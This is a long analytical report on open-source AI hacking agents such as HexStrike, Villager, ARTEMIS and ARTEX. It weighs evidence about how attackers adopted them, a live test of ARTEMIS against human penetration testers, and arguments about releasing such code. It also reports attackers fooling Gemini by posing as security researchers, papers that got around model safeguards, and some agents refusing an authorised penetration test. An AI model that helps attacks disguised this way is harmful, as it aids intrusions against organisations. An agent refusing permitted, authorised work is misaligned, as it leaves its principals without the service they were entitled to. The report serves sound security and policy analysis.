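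In *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2020) examined about 76,000 vulnerabilities disclosed between 2009 and 2018 and found evidence that attackers had exploited 4,183 of them, or 5.5 percent. About 9,700 of the 76,000 had public exploit code, including about half of the exploited ones. Attackers therefore exploited roughly one in five of the vulnerabilities with public code and one in thirty of the rest.

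The sevenfold difference is weaker evidence against publishing exploits than it looks, because part of it must come from which flaws researchers choose. They write exploits for serious bugs in popular software, and attackers want the same bugs. Attackers also exploited about 2,000 vulnerabilities for which nobody had published any code, so withholding code would not have stopped them.

The timing of an exploit's release probably matters too. In a 2021 volume of their series *Prioritization to Prediction*, Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute estimated that attackers got a head start of about 47 days when exploit code appeared before a patch. Metasploit and the agent frameworks mostly package exploits for flaws that already have patches, so they threaten the many organisations that are slow to install those patches.

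### Which open tools attackers adopt

In 2020, Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer searched malware samples and published accounts of known hacking groups for signs of 129 open-source offensive tools. He found that attackers at every level used them, from petty criminals to government hackers. Code libraries for hiding a program in another program's memory were especially popular, as were remote-access tools, which let an attacker control a computer from afar. Mimikatz, which extracts Windows passwords, dominated among tools for spreading through a network.

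The map shows that attackers adopted free tools, but not what effect the tools had. Without a free remote-access tool, a group might have written one, bought one or given up, and Litvak's data doesn't show which. At the least, free tools save attackers some work. They also make attackers harder to identify, because many groups use the same code.

Litvak found that attackers rarely adopted tools that took real understanding to use, even powerful ones, a finding that bears directly on agents. Litvak suggested that developers could discourage criminals by making tools more complicated, or could put unusual values in the code so that defenders would recognise it.

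Language models remove much of the protection that came from hacking tools being hard to use. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes activity probably linked to APT41, a hacking group based in China. On several occasions, the hackers gave Gemini, Google's model, the README pages of open-source tools and asked it to explain them and suggest uses. A framework such as HexStrike makes even that step unnecessary because it already describes the tools in a form the model can use. A tool that attackers ignored in 2020 because it was awkward to use may therefore become useful to them without any change to its code. Agents could raise the risk from older tools in general, and a comparison based only on the new framework's code would miss this.

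### The cracked copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike was always a paid product. A licence cost about $3,500 per user per year in 2020, and the seller screened its customers. Criminals got around this by using cracked copies, which had the licence check removed. In 2022 Google's Greg Sinclair identified 34 versions of Cobalt Strike among the copies he examined. Proofpoint, a company that filters email, found that attackers' use of the program grew by 161 percent between 2019 and 2020, when it had been on sale for seven or eight years.

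In March 2023 a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra (which now owns Cobalt Strike) and Health-ISAC (through which healthcare organisations share warnings) to disrupt servers that ran cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. Their case rested partly on copyright. Microsoft linked ransomware families that used the cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

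Police followed in June 2024 with Operation Morpheus, led by the UK's National Crime Agency. Over one week, investigators reported 690 internet addresses in 27 countries to the companies hosting them, and the companies took down 593. Fortra announced in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike seen in the wild had fallen by 80 percent in two years.

This is a success, but the 80 percent is Fortra's own count, and it covers copies of Cobalt Strike, not attacks. Some attackers had already moved to Brute Ratel, a commercial rival, or to Sliver, a free program that the security company Bishop Fox had published for testers. Fortra's figures no longer include criminals who switch to Sliver, even though they continue to attack.

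The legal method doesn't transfer well to open-source agents either. Fortra could complain that criminals had copied its product without permission, but the developer of an open-source framework has already given everyone permission to copy it, and often to change and redistribute it.

### What defenders gain

Security researchers give several reasons for publishing such tools anyway. A company can use a public exploit to check that its patch works. Students and small firms can practise with the same tools as specialists. Defenders can take a public tool apart and write rules that detect it, which is harder with a tool that one criminal group keeps to itself. Sinclair wrote such rules for the cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, and Google published them for anyone to use.

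Publication can also push a software maker to act. In 2011 the French programmer Benjamin Delpy noticed that Windows kept users' passwords in memory in a form an intruder could recover. By his account, Microsoft didn't think this needed fixing, because the intruder would already have to control the machine. Delpy then released Mimikatz to prove his point. Two years later Microsoft gave customers a way to turn the feature off, and in Windows 10 it was off by default. In the meantime intruders had adopted Mimikatz, and in 2017 Russian military hackers built it into NotPetya, a destructive program that did an estimated $10 billion of damage. Both sides of the argument reasonably cite this case.

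Some quantitative evidence suggests that public exploit code helps defenders. In a 2022 volume of *Prioritization to Prediction*, Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute compared ways for a company to decide which flaws to patch first. Patching flaws with public exploit code first reduced the company's exposure 11 times as effectively as going by the standard severity score. Some of this benefit is circular, since public code is a useful warning partly because attackers use it. But in the data from Jacobs and colleagues, half of the exploited flaws had no public code, so defenders had no such warning about them.

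Agents could bring defenders similar benefits. A company that can't afford regular penetration tests could point HexStrike at its own network and fix the flaws it finds. But finding flaws faster helps only if the company can also read the results, install the patches and restart its systems faster, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the company hasn't fixed.

It is less clear whether agents undermine detection rules. Check Point warned that fixed rules would no longer be enough against HexStrike and urged companies to adopt AI systems that adapt as an attack unfolds. It sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in this advice. CISA, with more than a year of further evidence, recommends familiar measures such as prompt patching, exposing fewer systems to the internet and using phishing-resistant logins. If the attack techniques haven't changed, defences aimed at them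 should still work, though they may have to work faster and more often.

### HexStrike AI: what Check Point saw

On 26 August 2025 Citrix disclosed three vulnerabilities in NetScaler, equipment that many companies use to manage traffic and remote access to their networks. About a week later Check Point reported that attackers on underground forums were discussing using HexStrike to exploit them. Check Point called HexStrike "a watershed moment" and wrote that attackers were already applying it to new vulnerabilities.

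The evidence for Check Point's claims was a set of forum posts. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* describes them more carefully, as screenshots of posts by "alleged threat actors". The posts support some of the claims much better than others.

| Claim | Evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers were interested in HexStrike | Forum posts soon after the Citrix disclosure | Interest, fairly convincingly |
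| HexStrike had found vulnerable NetScaler equipment | Lists of systems offered for sale | Scanning, if the sellers were honest about the tool |
| HexStrike had broken into NetScaler equipment | A post in Russian | That somebody said so |
| Exploitation time fell from days to under ten minutes | Attackers' claims | No measured time |
| Attackers were exploiting one of the Citrix flaws | Backdoors on compromised equipment | Real intrusions, with no demonstrated link to HexStrike |

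In its summary, Check Point attributes the ten-minute figure to attackers, who "claim" to have cut the time needed for exploitation. Later, Check Point itself says that a task that took days or weeks can now be "initiated" in under ten minutes. Starting an attack in ten minutes is much less impressive than finishing one, and a person with a working exploit could also start quickly. Nobody published a test in which HexStrike and a human attacked the same equipment.

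Check Point's account of the timing is also loose. It places the first discussions within hours of HexStrike's release in one passage and within 12 hours of the Citrix disclosure in another. Unless the two events coincided, what attackers did in those hours can't be evidence of how quickly they adopted the framework.

The confirmed intrusions came from a different source. Attackers were already exploiting one of the three flaws, a zero-day, when Citrix announced it, and they had left backdoors on the equipment they broke into. Check Point mentions the backdoors in the same sentence as the forum posts about HexStrike, so a hurried reader could easily conclude that attackers had used HexStrike to install them.

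OECD's *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025) is an entry in a public database of AI incidents. Its summary, which is labeled as AI-generated, presents the Citrix breaches as fact and HexStrike as their direct cause. A researcher counting incidents in the database would therefore include this as a confirmed HexStrike attack, although the claim began as a boast on a forum.

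Some coverage also exaggerated the software itself. Check Point wrote in its summary that HexStrike had more than 150 specialised AI agents, but elsewhere in the same article it described the 150 as security tools, and SC Media reported more than a dozen specialised agents. The difference matters for marginal risk. Most of what HexStrike offered was software criminals already had, such as Nmap, whereas 150 new AI attackers would have been a large addition.

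Check Point still had good reason to warn people, because companies with vulnerable Citrix equipment needed to patch it at once, whatever tool the attackers used. The forum posts also turned out to be a fair sign of where attackers' interest was heading, though no one could have known that from the posts at the time.

### Villager: who made it and how it works

Villager came from a more obscure source, a group called Cyberspike, which published it on 23 July 2025 on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the standard place to download software written in Python. The Hacker News (2025) describes the uploader as a former member of a Chinese capture-the-flag (hacking competition) team.

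Regalado and Rousseau traced Cyberspike to a Chinese company registered as a developer of AI software. They found no working website and no other sign of ordinary business. In 2023 Cyberspike sold an earlier product for controlling other people's computers. The three components that Regalado and Rousseau show were identical to those of AsyncRAT, a remote-access tool published on GitHub in 2019 and since used by attackers worldwide. The product also included Mimikatz.

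The company behind Villager had earlier repackaged open tools that were popular with criminals. Regalado and Rousseau suspect that this earlier product was meant partly for malicious use. The tools alone don't prove bad intentions, since legitimate testers use Mimikatz too, but the product could also take over webcams and Discord accounts, which is hard to explain as ordinary penetration testing.

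Villager combines Kali Linux tools, an automated browser and the ability to run code directly. It uses a database of 4,201 prompts to help the model plan, and another component forces the model's answers into a fixed format so that the rest of the program can rely on them. Like AIRecon, it runs its tools in containers. Villager's containers delete themselves and their logs after 24 hours. Temporary containers are common in ordinary software, but a professional tester normally wants to keep the records because the client may ask what happened.

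Regalado and Rousseau name no victim, but they write that they found Villager "in active use on VirusTotal" and take this as proof that attackers had deployed it. As with PromptLock, a file's presence on VirusTotal shows only that someone uploaded it. The uploader may have been an attacker, a victim, a cautious customer or a security researcher.

### What 11,000 downloads mean

Villager became famous for its download count. Regalado and Rousseau reported 10,030 downloads, and the total had reached nearly 11,000 by the time Infosecurity Magazine published *Chinese AI Villager Pen Testing Tool Hits 11,000 PyPI Downloads*. The headline of ITPro's *This DeepSeek-powered pen testing tool could be a Cobalt Strike successor* attributed 10,000 downloads to hackers, although the people who downloaded Villager were not necessarily all criminals.

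PyPI counts downloads rather than people, so one user who installs a package on five machines adds five to the count. Companies that automatically copy everything on PyPI and security firms that check new packages for malware also add downloads, and developers' build systems may fetch the same package many times a day. The count leaves out copies shared in other ways, so a package could have more users than downloads, though this is unlikely for one that is new and little known.

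The pace of the downloads also hints at automation. Villager was downloaded 10,030 times in the 50 days between its release and Regalado and Rousseau's publication, an average of about 200 a day. During their investigation, they saw a little over 200 downloads every three days, or roughly 70 a day, so most of the downloads must have come in bursts at other times. The version they examined was labelled development build 52, and if Cyberspike uploaded many such builds, automatic systems would have fetched each one. This is a guess, but it fits the numbers at least as well as 10,000 hackers downloading the tool.

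Even an exact count of users would not show how many got Villager to work, how many had permission to test their targets, or how many broke into anything. AIRecon's stars and forks are no better as a measure of harm.

### Whose model does Villager use?

Villager's public code does not include the model it uses. Regalado and Rousseau report that Villager works with DeepSeek v3, an open-weight model, through an OpenAI-compatible interface. They also found a test script in the package that sends requests to a custom model on Cyberspike's server.

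A test script is weak evidence that every copy of Villager relied on that server, because developers often leave such scripts in a package by accident. Many programs for running local models use the same interface format, so a user could probably connect Villager to a different host, or to a model at home, fairly easily.

Villager depends more clearly on its maker, Cyberspike, for its Kali Linux container, which comes from a server that Cyberspike runs. Cyberspike could presumably see which addresses downloaded the container, replace it or shut the server down. Users who already had the container could keep using it for a while, and skilled users could substitute another version of Kali.

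When Villager's requests do go to Cyberspike's model, the API provider that could block misuse is also the maker of the hacking tool. Cyberspike has no public abuse policy and hardly any public presence. Both honest testers and criminals would have good reason to switch to a local model, but the download count can't show whether any of them did.

### Did either tool follow Cobalt Strike?

Regalado and Rousseau warned of a "realistic risk" that Villager would follow Cobalt Strike from legitimate work into wide criminal use. By early December 2026 there was little sign that this had happened. Villager is not among the five frameworks that CISA names as ones it has seen attackers use. CISA introduces the list with "such as", so this doesn't rule Villager out, and an attacker who used it with a local model might leave few clues. The reports described here that Google, Check Point and CISA published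 after the September 2025 warnings include no named victim and no confirmed Villager intrusion.

Attackers soon used HexStrike in real operations. In late 2025 APT31, another China-based group, tried it with Gemini. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, APT31 passed off its work as security research and had the model analyse the results of tests against specific targets in the United States. Google doesn't report a successful break-in. It disabled the assets that APT31 had used and improved Gemini's defences with what it had learned, which it could do only because APT31 had chosen a hosted model.

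Google reported a more serious case in May 2026. A suspected China-linked group had used HexStrike with Strix, an agent framework, against a Japanese technology firm and a large East Asian cybersecurity platform. HexStrike did the reconnaissance, while Strix looked for vulnerabilities and checked whether they were real. Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded that such combinations could search for weaknesses on a large scale with little human oversight. It again did not say that the attackers got in.

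CISA has since confirmed incidents in the United States involving HexStrike and other frameworks. Its spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). The alert doesn't break down the incidents by framework, so it is unclear how many involved HexStrike.

The prediction thus came closer to the truth for HexStrike, which Regalado and Rousseau were not writing about. But HexStrike has too much competition to have become what Cobalt Strike was around 2020, the program that defenders expected to find in one intrusion after another. The Shadowserver Foundation's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) describes daily internet scans for exposed copies of 15 agentic frameworks, not counting general-purpose tools. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April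 2026* (2026) reports that several criminal operations in spring 2026 relied for weeks at a time on Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary commercial coding agent.

Attackers also seem less attached to any one framework now than they were to Cobalt Strike. Assured (2026) describes a campaign against FortiGate firewalls whose operator used HexStrike in December 2025 and replaced it with a home-made tool within eight weeks. The new tool did much the same job, passing reconnaissance data to language models through MCP. Cobalt Strike was difficult to replace because its makers had put years of work into it. HexStrike relies mostly on the model's intelligence and existing security tools, so the code connecting them is comparatively easy to rewrite, especially with AI help.

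## ARTEMIS: a research agent tested against professionals and then released

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025) reports a test in which the researchers' agent framework, ARTEMIS, and ten professional penetration testers searched the same live university network for vulnerabilities. HexStrike and Villager never had this kind of test. The researchers, from Stanford University, Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Gray Swan AI, also released the code for anyone to use and gave four reasons for doing so.

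### The experiment

Jones (2025), one of the study's leaders, explains in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* that the network belonged to Stanford's computer science department. The network had about 8,000 hosts (computers and other connected devices) on 12 subnets, five of which were open only to users of the university's VPN. The university already scanned for vulnerabilities every month. The researchers gave each tester $2,000, an account with a student's permissions and a machine running Kali Linux, and asked for at least ten hours of work. ARTEMIS used the same kind of machine and ran for 16 hours, but only its first ten hours counted.

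In ARTEMIS, one model acts as a supervisor that keeps a task list and assigns work to sub-agents, up to eight at a time in this study. Another part of the program tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. The researchers ran two versions. One used GPT-5 throughout, and the other rotated among five supervisor models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents.

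Each valid finding earned points for severity, from 1 (informational) to 8 (critical), and for difficulty. The researchers rated how hard the flaw was to detect (d) and to exploit (e), each on a scale up to 10. Exploiting the flaw earned d + e points for difficulty, while only confirming that it existed earned d − 0.2e. The scoring therefore favours participants who exploit flaws over those who only confirm them. For a flaw with d = 2 and e = 8, exploiting it earns 10 difficulty points and confirming it earns 0.4.

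| Rank of 15 | Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best human | 13 | 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best human | 8 | 8 | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| 8 | Sixth-best human | 4 | 4 | 53.0 |
| 11 | Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring human | 3 | 3 | 25.4 |

The mixed version's high rank doesn't depend much on how Lin and colleagues weighted the points. That version would have come second on severity alone and third on difficulty alone. But they ran each version once, and they acknowledge that the sample is too small for statistical tests.

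Both sides may also have had a head start. The winning human had studied the network from outside before receiving a machine. According to one appendix, the researchers designed a second version of ARTEMIS after comparing its approach with one human tester's. Another appendix lists findings from a run that the ranking leaves out. If the ranked runs came after that redesign, ARTEMIS's makers had already seen how a good tester approached this network.

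Other agents did much worse than ARTEMIS. Claude Code and a framework called MAPTA refused the task, and Incalmo got stuck during reconnaissance, so all three found nothing. Codex stopped after 17 minutes. ARTEMIS used some of the same models without refusals, so much of the difference came from its framework.

### What it did worse than people, and what it cost

ARTEMIS struggled with tasks that needed a graphical interface. Eight of the ten testers found a Windows machine that anyone could control through a remote console in a web browser. ARTEMIS reported minor misconfigurations on that kind of console and moved on. The best testers, by contrast, tended to use one break-in to get further into the network.

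ARTEMIS also made more mistakes than the people did. The GPT-5 version submitted four wrong findings and one duplicate, and the mixed version submitted two wrong findings. The ten people together submitted 71 findings, of which one was wrong and one was a duplicate. In one case, ARTEMIS mistook a redirect to the login page for a successful login, an error a person would have noticed at once.

Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that people had found. It found each at least once, so they concluded that it had more trouble noticing flaws than exploiting them. But the results were inconsistent, as it found the remote console when told only which machine to examine and missed it when given the most detailed hint.

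None of the human testers broke into one old server, because their browsers refused to load its login page. Both versions of ARTEMIS got in by working from the command line. ARTEMIS could also follow up several leads at once, whereas one tester noted a promising server and never went back to it.

The GPT-5 version, which came seventh, cost $18.21 an hour, and the mixed version, which came second, cost $59. Lin and colleagues compare these costs with about $60 an hour for a human tester, based on an average US salary of $125,034. Euronews (2025) reported nine vulnerabilities and a cost of $18 an hour as if one version had achieved both.

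These figures include only the fees for the models. Someone also watched ARTEMIS the whole time, and paying that person even $30 an hour would raise the cheap version's cost from $18 to $48 an hour. An attacker who doesn't care about breaking things can skip this expense, so the $18 figure is more realistic for a criminal than for a careful company.

### How the researchers supervised it

A member of the research team followed each session live and could stop it by killing the program, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection. These monitors were computer science students trained by the university's IT department. A member of the IT staff also watched the network's logs. The rules banned phishing, contact with systems outside the listed subnets, and anything likely to destroy data, knock a service offline or lock people out of their accounts. The researchers saw no violations.

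This supervision also made the test easier. The IT staff knew about the experiment and let through actions they would normally have blocked, so the results don't show how ARTEMIS would fare against defenders who were trying to stop it. Jones writes that ARTEMIS worked "without human oversight", which is true only in the sense that nobody steered it.

Happe and colleagues point out that human oversight of this kind prevents accidents but not deliberate misuse, since a malicious operator can approve the attack. Downloading ARTEMIS also does not provide the monitors, the IT staff or the university's permission. Ho, who also worked on ARTEMIS, has since addressed accidents in *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, with a pilot test of whether four models could find flaws in a web application and a simulated water-treatment plant without disrupting them.

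### Does dual use favour release?

The Stanford Trinity project released the code for *ARTEMIS* under an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it. At least one other GitHub user keeps a fork. The standard setup needs an account with OpenAI or OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, so most users will still depend on a provider's API unless they change the setup.

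Lin and colleagues' first reason for releasing ARTEMIS is that it is dual-use. It is, but a dual-use tool can still help attackers far more than defenders, and the case for release requires defenders to gain more than attackers. Lin and colleagues argue that they do, because human testing is too expensive to run continuously and commercial agents such as XBOW are closed and inaccessible to many organisations.

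This has some merit, and before the paper came out, Stanford fixed every flaw that the study identified. But Stanford had people who could sort through the GPT-5 version's 11 findings and discard the five that were wrong or repeated. A small company might spend days on those five, while an attacker who follows a false lead loses a few minutes of computing time.

Defenders can also benefit from a tool that isn't public. Happe and colleagues cite Mozilla, which made 423 security fixes to its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. One version of Firefox contained 271 fixes that came from using Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners. But defenders outside the selected group have to wait for access, and the US government opposed Anthropic's plan to let more companies in.

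In *Responsible Development of Offensive AI*, Marinelli (2025) tries to separate acceptable from unacceptable tools by type. Marinelli considers agents that solve hacking exercises worth developing and AI-powered malware too dangerous to justify. ARTEMIS falls between the two, since its makers built it for real networks but meant it for testers. Marinelli doesn't apply the distinction strictly, and links to code that reproduces an AI-powered email worm.

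### "Others have released similar tools"

Lin and colleagues also argue that releasing ARTEMIS adds minimal risk, because other teams have released similar tools and such tools are easy to build. Their own results count against the first reason, because ARTEMIS did much better than other tools on a real network, where an attacker would want to use it. With GPT-5 as the model, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 there, Codex 38.6 and CyAgent, another public framework, 19.4. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, ARTEMIS scored only slightly higher than CyAgent (48.6 percent against 45.9).

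The second half is stronger. The researchers built ARTEMIS's sub-agents by modifying Codex, whose code was already public, which another skilled team could have done but a criminal without those skills could not. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concedes that the expertise needed to build its own attack framework is a real barrier for the median attacker, while well-resourced attackers gain little from the framework. It stresses the latter because they are the main target of policy on offensive AI. But less skilled criminals can also do plenty of damage, and a free framework helps them most.

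If ARTEMIS is much like earlier tools, the benefit of releasing it is also small, because defenders can already use those tools. Lin and colleagues' case for release depends on ARTEMIS being a big improvement for small organisations and a negligible one for criminals. That could be true if criminals already had private tools of similar quality, but the paper gives no evidence that they do.

The argument that others have released similar tools is weakest when researchers use it repeatedly, because small additions accumulate, as Tse and colleagues point out for models. Suppose each of ten releases cuts the remaining work needed for an attack by 10 percent. Together they cut it by about 65 percent, though no single release looks dramatic. Lin and colleagues took their four reasons from the papers on Cybench and BountyBench, two benchmarks that several of the same researchers had helped to build,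 and the next author can now cite ARTEMIS. The argument can therefore justify releasing a near-copy, but not a clear improvement, and it can't show that the series as a whole is safe. Showing that would require someone to fix the baseline at a date before the series began and estimate what all the releases since then have added.

CISA's alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, reports numerous incidents in 2026. Happe and colleagues mention two cases from July of that year: JadePuffer, the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely by itself, and an autonomous attack on Thailand's finance ministry that used an open-source framework. None of the incidents described so far involved ARTEMIS.

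Attackers have now adopted several such frameworks, so it is hard to call the risk from the group minimal. For ARTEMIS alone, the claim of minimal risk has probably become more accurate, because attackers have so many alternatives that deleting it would change little. But the same is true of most of the alternatives, so their developers could all make this argument.

Lin and colleagues tested ARTEMIS with models from 2025, but users can connect newer ones through a setting. Cochise's success rates rose at least 16-fold with newer models, so a judgement about ARTEMIS from December 2025 may already be out of date. Lin and colleagues kept their four reasons unchanged when ICLR, a machine-learning conference, published the paper in 2026.

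### Evidence for regulators and reproducible science

Regulators did need evidence of this kind. Jones notes that Anthropic had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Cybench, Incalmo and another benchmark, and had concluded that it couldn't yet substantially increase the number or scale of catastrophic cyberattacks. On Stanford's network Incalmo found nothing, while ARTEMIS found critical flaws with older models. A developer that tests its model in a weak framework can thus underestimate the risk. (Jones's article also advertises Gray Swan's testing services, so the company gains if developers accept this.)

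But a regulator can learn this from the paper and could ask the researchers for the code. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* objects that such requests make independent evaluation depend on the institutions whose claims are being checked. This is a serious problem when an AI company decides who may test its own model, and less so when a university decides who may use a hacking agent, though the university could still refuse its critics access.

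Reproducibility is a weaker reason for releasing ARTEMIS than it sounds, because the code can't reproduce the main result. Stanford has fixed the flaws, the testers already know the network, and providers will eventually retire the models. Other researchers can still use the code to check how ARTEMIS works, repeat the Cybench test or try it on their own networks. Lin and colleagues also plan to build copies of the test environment, which would probably help reproducibility more than the agent does and be less useful to attackers.

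### How other researchers handle the risk

Most papers on such agents discuss release less openly than Lin and colleagues do. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) surveys 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that introduced autonomous hacking agents. It first appeared in June 2025, and the counts below come from its August 2026 version.

| What the papers report | Share of the 54 papers |
|---|---|
| Protecting the laboratory from the agent | 91% |
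| Recognising that the work is dual-use | 57% |
| Releasing the source code publicly | 39% |
| Getting around a model's safeguards | 17%, none of which told the provider |
| A concrete measure against misuse | 15% |
| Withholding or restricting code for security reasons | 7% |
| Weighing harms against benefits and explaining the decision | 7% |

Researchers therefore protect their own laboratories much more often than the people whom someone else might attack with the agent. Only eight papers report a concrete measure against misuse, and in four of them that measure was withholding code or prompts. Researchers who released code or prompts acknowledged the danger more often than those who didn't (in 70 percent of papers against 44), perhaps because they felt more need to defend themselves. The survey counts only what papers report, so some researchers may have taken precautions without mentioning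 them. Compared with the surveyed papers, Lin and colleagues explain their decision unusually well, but their ethics statement names no measure to limit misuse of the released code.

According to a July 2026 paper by Happe and colleagues, improvements in models have made it much less convincing for authors to argue, as many have, that their agents are too weak to be misused. (Happe also wrote the survey's codebook, so the two papers are not independent.) They add that the usual compromise in security research doesn't work for agents. Someone who discovers a flaw in a product can warn its maker, wait for a patch and then publish. An agent can attack many different products, so there is no single maker to warn.

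Happe and colleagues also argue that earlier tools always had some limit that offset their dangers. Metasploit, for example, gave more people access to exploits, but its collection was fixed and the operator chose the targets. With an agent, the actions, the damage and the users are hard to predict. The researchers therefore suggest proportionate restrictions on models and tools until defenders are better prepared or reliable technical safeguards exist. The parts that help attackers would be available only through structured access, meaning that vetted people use them through an interface the owner monitors.

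Their advice on models is harder to apply. They support open-weight models because defenders need them, but want models with offensive capabilities to stay closed. Most strong general-purpose models now have such capabilities, so following this advice could mean keeping most of them closed.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* argues the opposite, that gates hurt poorly funded defenders most while well-resourced attackers get around them. Neither side can cite a measurement. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, cites a 2020 argument by Shevlane and Dafoe that publication helps attackers in some fields and defenders in others. The survey adds that no public benchmark yet measures this balance for agents that work autonomously from start to finish.

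### Partial release

Some researchers release only part of their work. Dhakal and colleagues, who tested Codex on web-hacking challenges, released their test code, results tables and a few redacted examples of what the agents did. They withheld the full logs, which contain many working attacks. Other researchers can check the scores without getting a ready-made collection of exploits. The protection is modest, because anyone can run Codex on the same public challenges and produce new logs.

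The release plan in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* has a similar weakness. The plan is to release the framework and attack strategies openly, but to share the text of successful harmful attacks with researchers on request. Someone with the framework may be able to generate similar text without asking.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) has a stricter release policy. A worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, so an accident or a leak could do a lot of harm. Only the research team can use the code for now, and its university is working out how vetted researchers could apply for access. The team plans to publish the test environment and its containment methods, which other laboratories can use without the worm.

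*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes decoy systems that lure hacking agents away from real ones. To test the decoys, the researchers used ARTEX as the attacker, on a closed network where it could reach only its model provider. They plan to release the defence, the test tasks and the containment setup, but not their build of ARTEX. Withholding the attacking agent works well when the research is about defence and the agent is only used for testing, but in the ARTEMIS research the agent was the main result.

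Lin and colleagues could still have published the paper and given the code to vetted defenders first. Someone would have had to do the vetting, some small organisations would have missed out, and a single leak would have ended the restriction. But the researchers could have lifted the restriction later, whereas they can't recall code once others have copied it. A delay of a few months would also have let them test ARTEMIS with the much stronger models that arrived around November 2025 before releasing the code.

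## ARTEX: from public release to worldwide intrusions

Attackers began using ARTEX, a free agent framework similar to ARTEMIS in name and stated purpose, within weeks of its release in summer 2026. By November they had used it against banks, foreign ministries and technology companies, and the FBI was warning about it by name. The case is unusually well documented, partly because some attackers left their own servers publicly accessible.

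### Release and design

A GitHub account called Autumn-27 published ARTEX, almost certainly in July. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) gives that month, as does ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which summarises an article in The Hacker News. The FBI also estimates that the project collected 1,500 to 2,000 stars within ten weeks, and the developer took it down on 8 October, ten weeks after 30 July. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, dates the release to August, possibly because the known misuse began that month.

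According to Greig, press reports identify the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. The developer said the tool was meant for authorised security testing within a defined scope. AIRecon and METATRON come with similar disclaimers. On 8 October the developer wrote on GitHub that malicious actors had abused the tool, and denied responsibility for their crimes. The developer also removed the code, but others had already copied it.

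An ARTEX user names a target and an objective in ordinary language, such as getting into a company's network. *ARTEX* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a lead agent that coordinates two kinds of helper, one that plans and one that does the work. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) explains that the agents share what they find and change tactics when something fails, so they can work around the clock without constant supervision.

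Little of this was new, since Villager and ARTEMIS already worked in much the same way in 2025. But the models had improved a good deal since then, which is probably a large part of why ARTEX worked so well for attackers. ARTEX has no model of its own, and the FBI lists Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi among the models it can use.

### The first attacks

The FBI dates malicious use of ARTEX to "at least August 2026" but doesn't describe the earliest case. One of the first campaigns to become public targeted South Korean financial institutions. The security company CrowdStrike found servers connected with the campaign and reported on 7 October that the attackers had stolen data. CrowdStrike could not identify them (*Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, 2026). The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October. The FBI says the attackers were financially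 motivated and took the personal information of about 67,000 people.

Greig reports that attackers also used ARTEX against Japanese financial institutions, and that the attacks caused a national scandal in both Japan and South Korea. The article doesn't give the number of Japanese victims or stolen records, so the South Korean case is much better documented.

Groups linked to the Chinese state also used ARTEX. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes how one of them, Storm-0940, tried to break into software suppliers to reach other companies. Greig writes that Microsoft blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for a similar attack through ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' IT. In November, the developer platform Railway and the blockchain company Chainstack also reported attacks involving ARTEX, according to Sabin.

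As recently as September, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that the more advanced attackers were only beginning to move from simple prompts to agents.

### Targeted and breached

The best-known figure in the ARTEX case, 200 organisations in 11 days, comes from CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026), a report of 29 October on a China-linked spying group active since 2021. Starting on 17 October, CrowdStrike watched attacks coming from a single ARTEX controller, the server the group used to run its agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), this server intermittently exposed the group's tools, target lists and transcripts of what the agents had done. CrowdStrike recovered some of the transcripts.

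Attackers' own transcripts are much better evidence than the forum posts behind the 2025 HexStrike warnings. But the public knows about the transcripts only through CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks. Bot Mutiny points out that neither CrowdStrike nor the press report it draws on cites confirmation from a government or a victim.

Vapor Panda targeted over 200 organisations. *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a successful break-in at nine of them. According to Cornelißen, the agents tried common passwords and scanned for login details at twelve or more others. Vapor Panda may have done little more than list some of the remaining 180 or so as targets.

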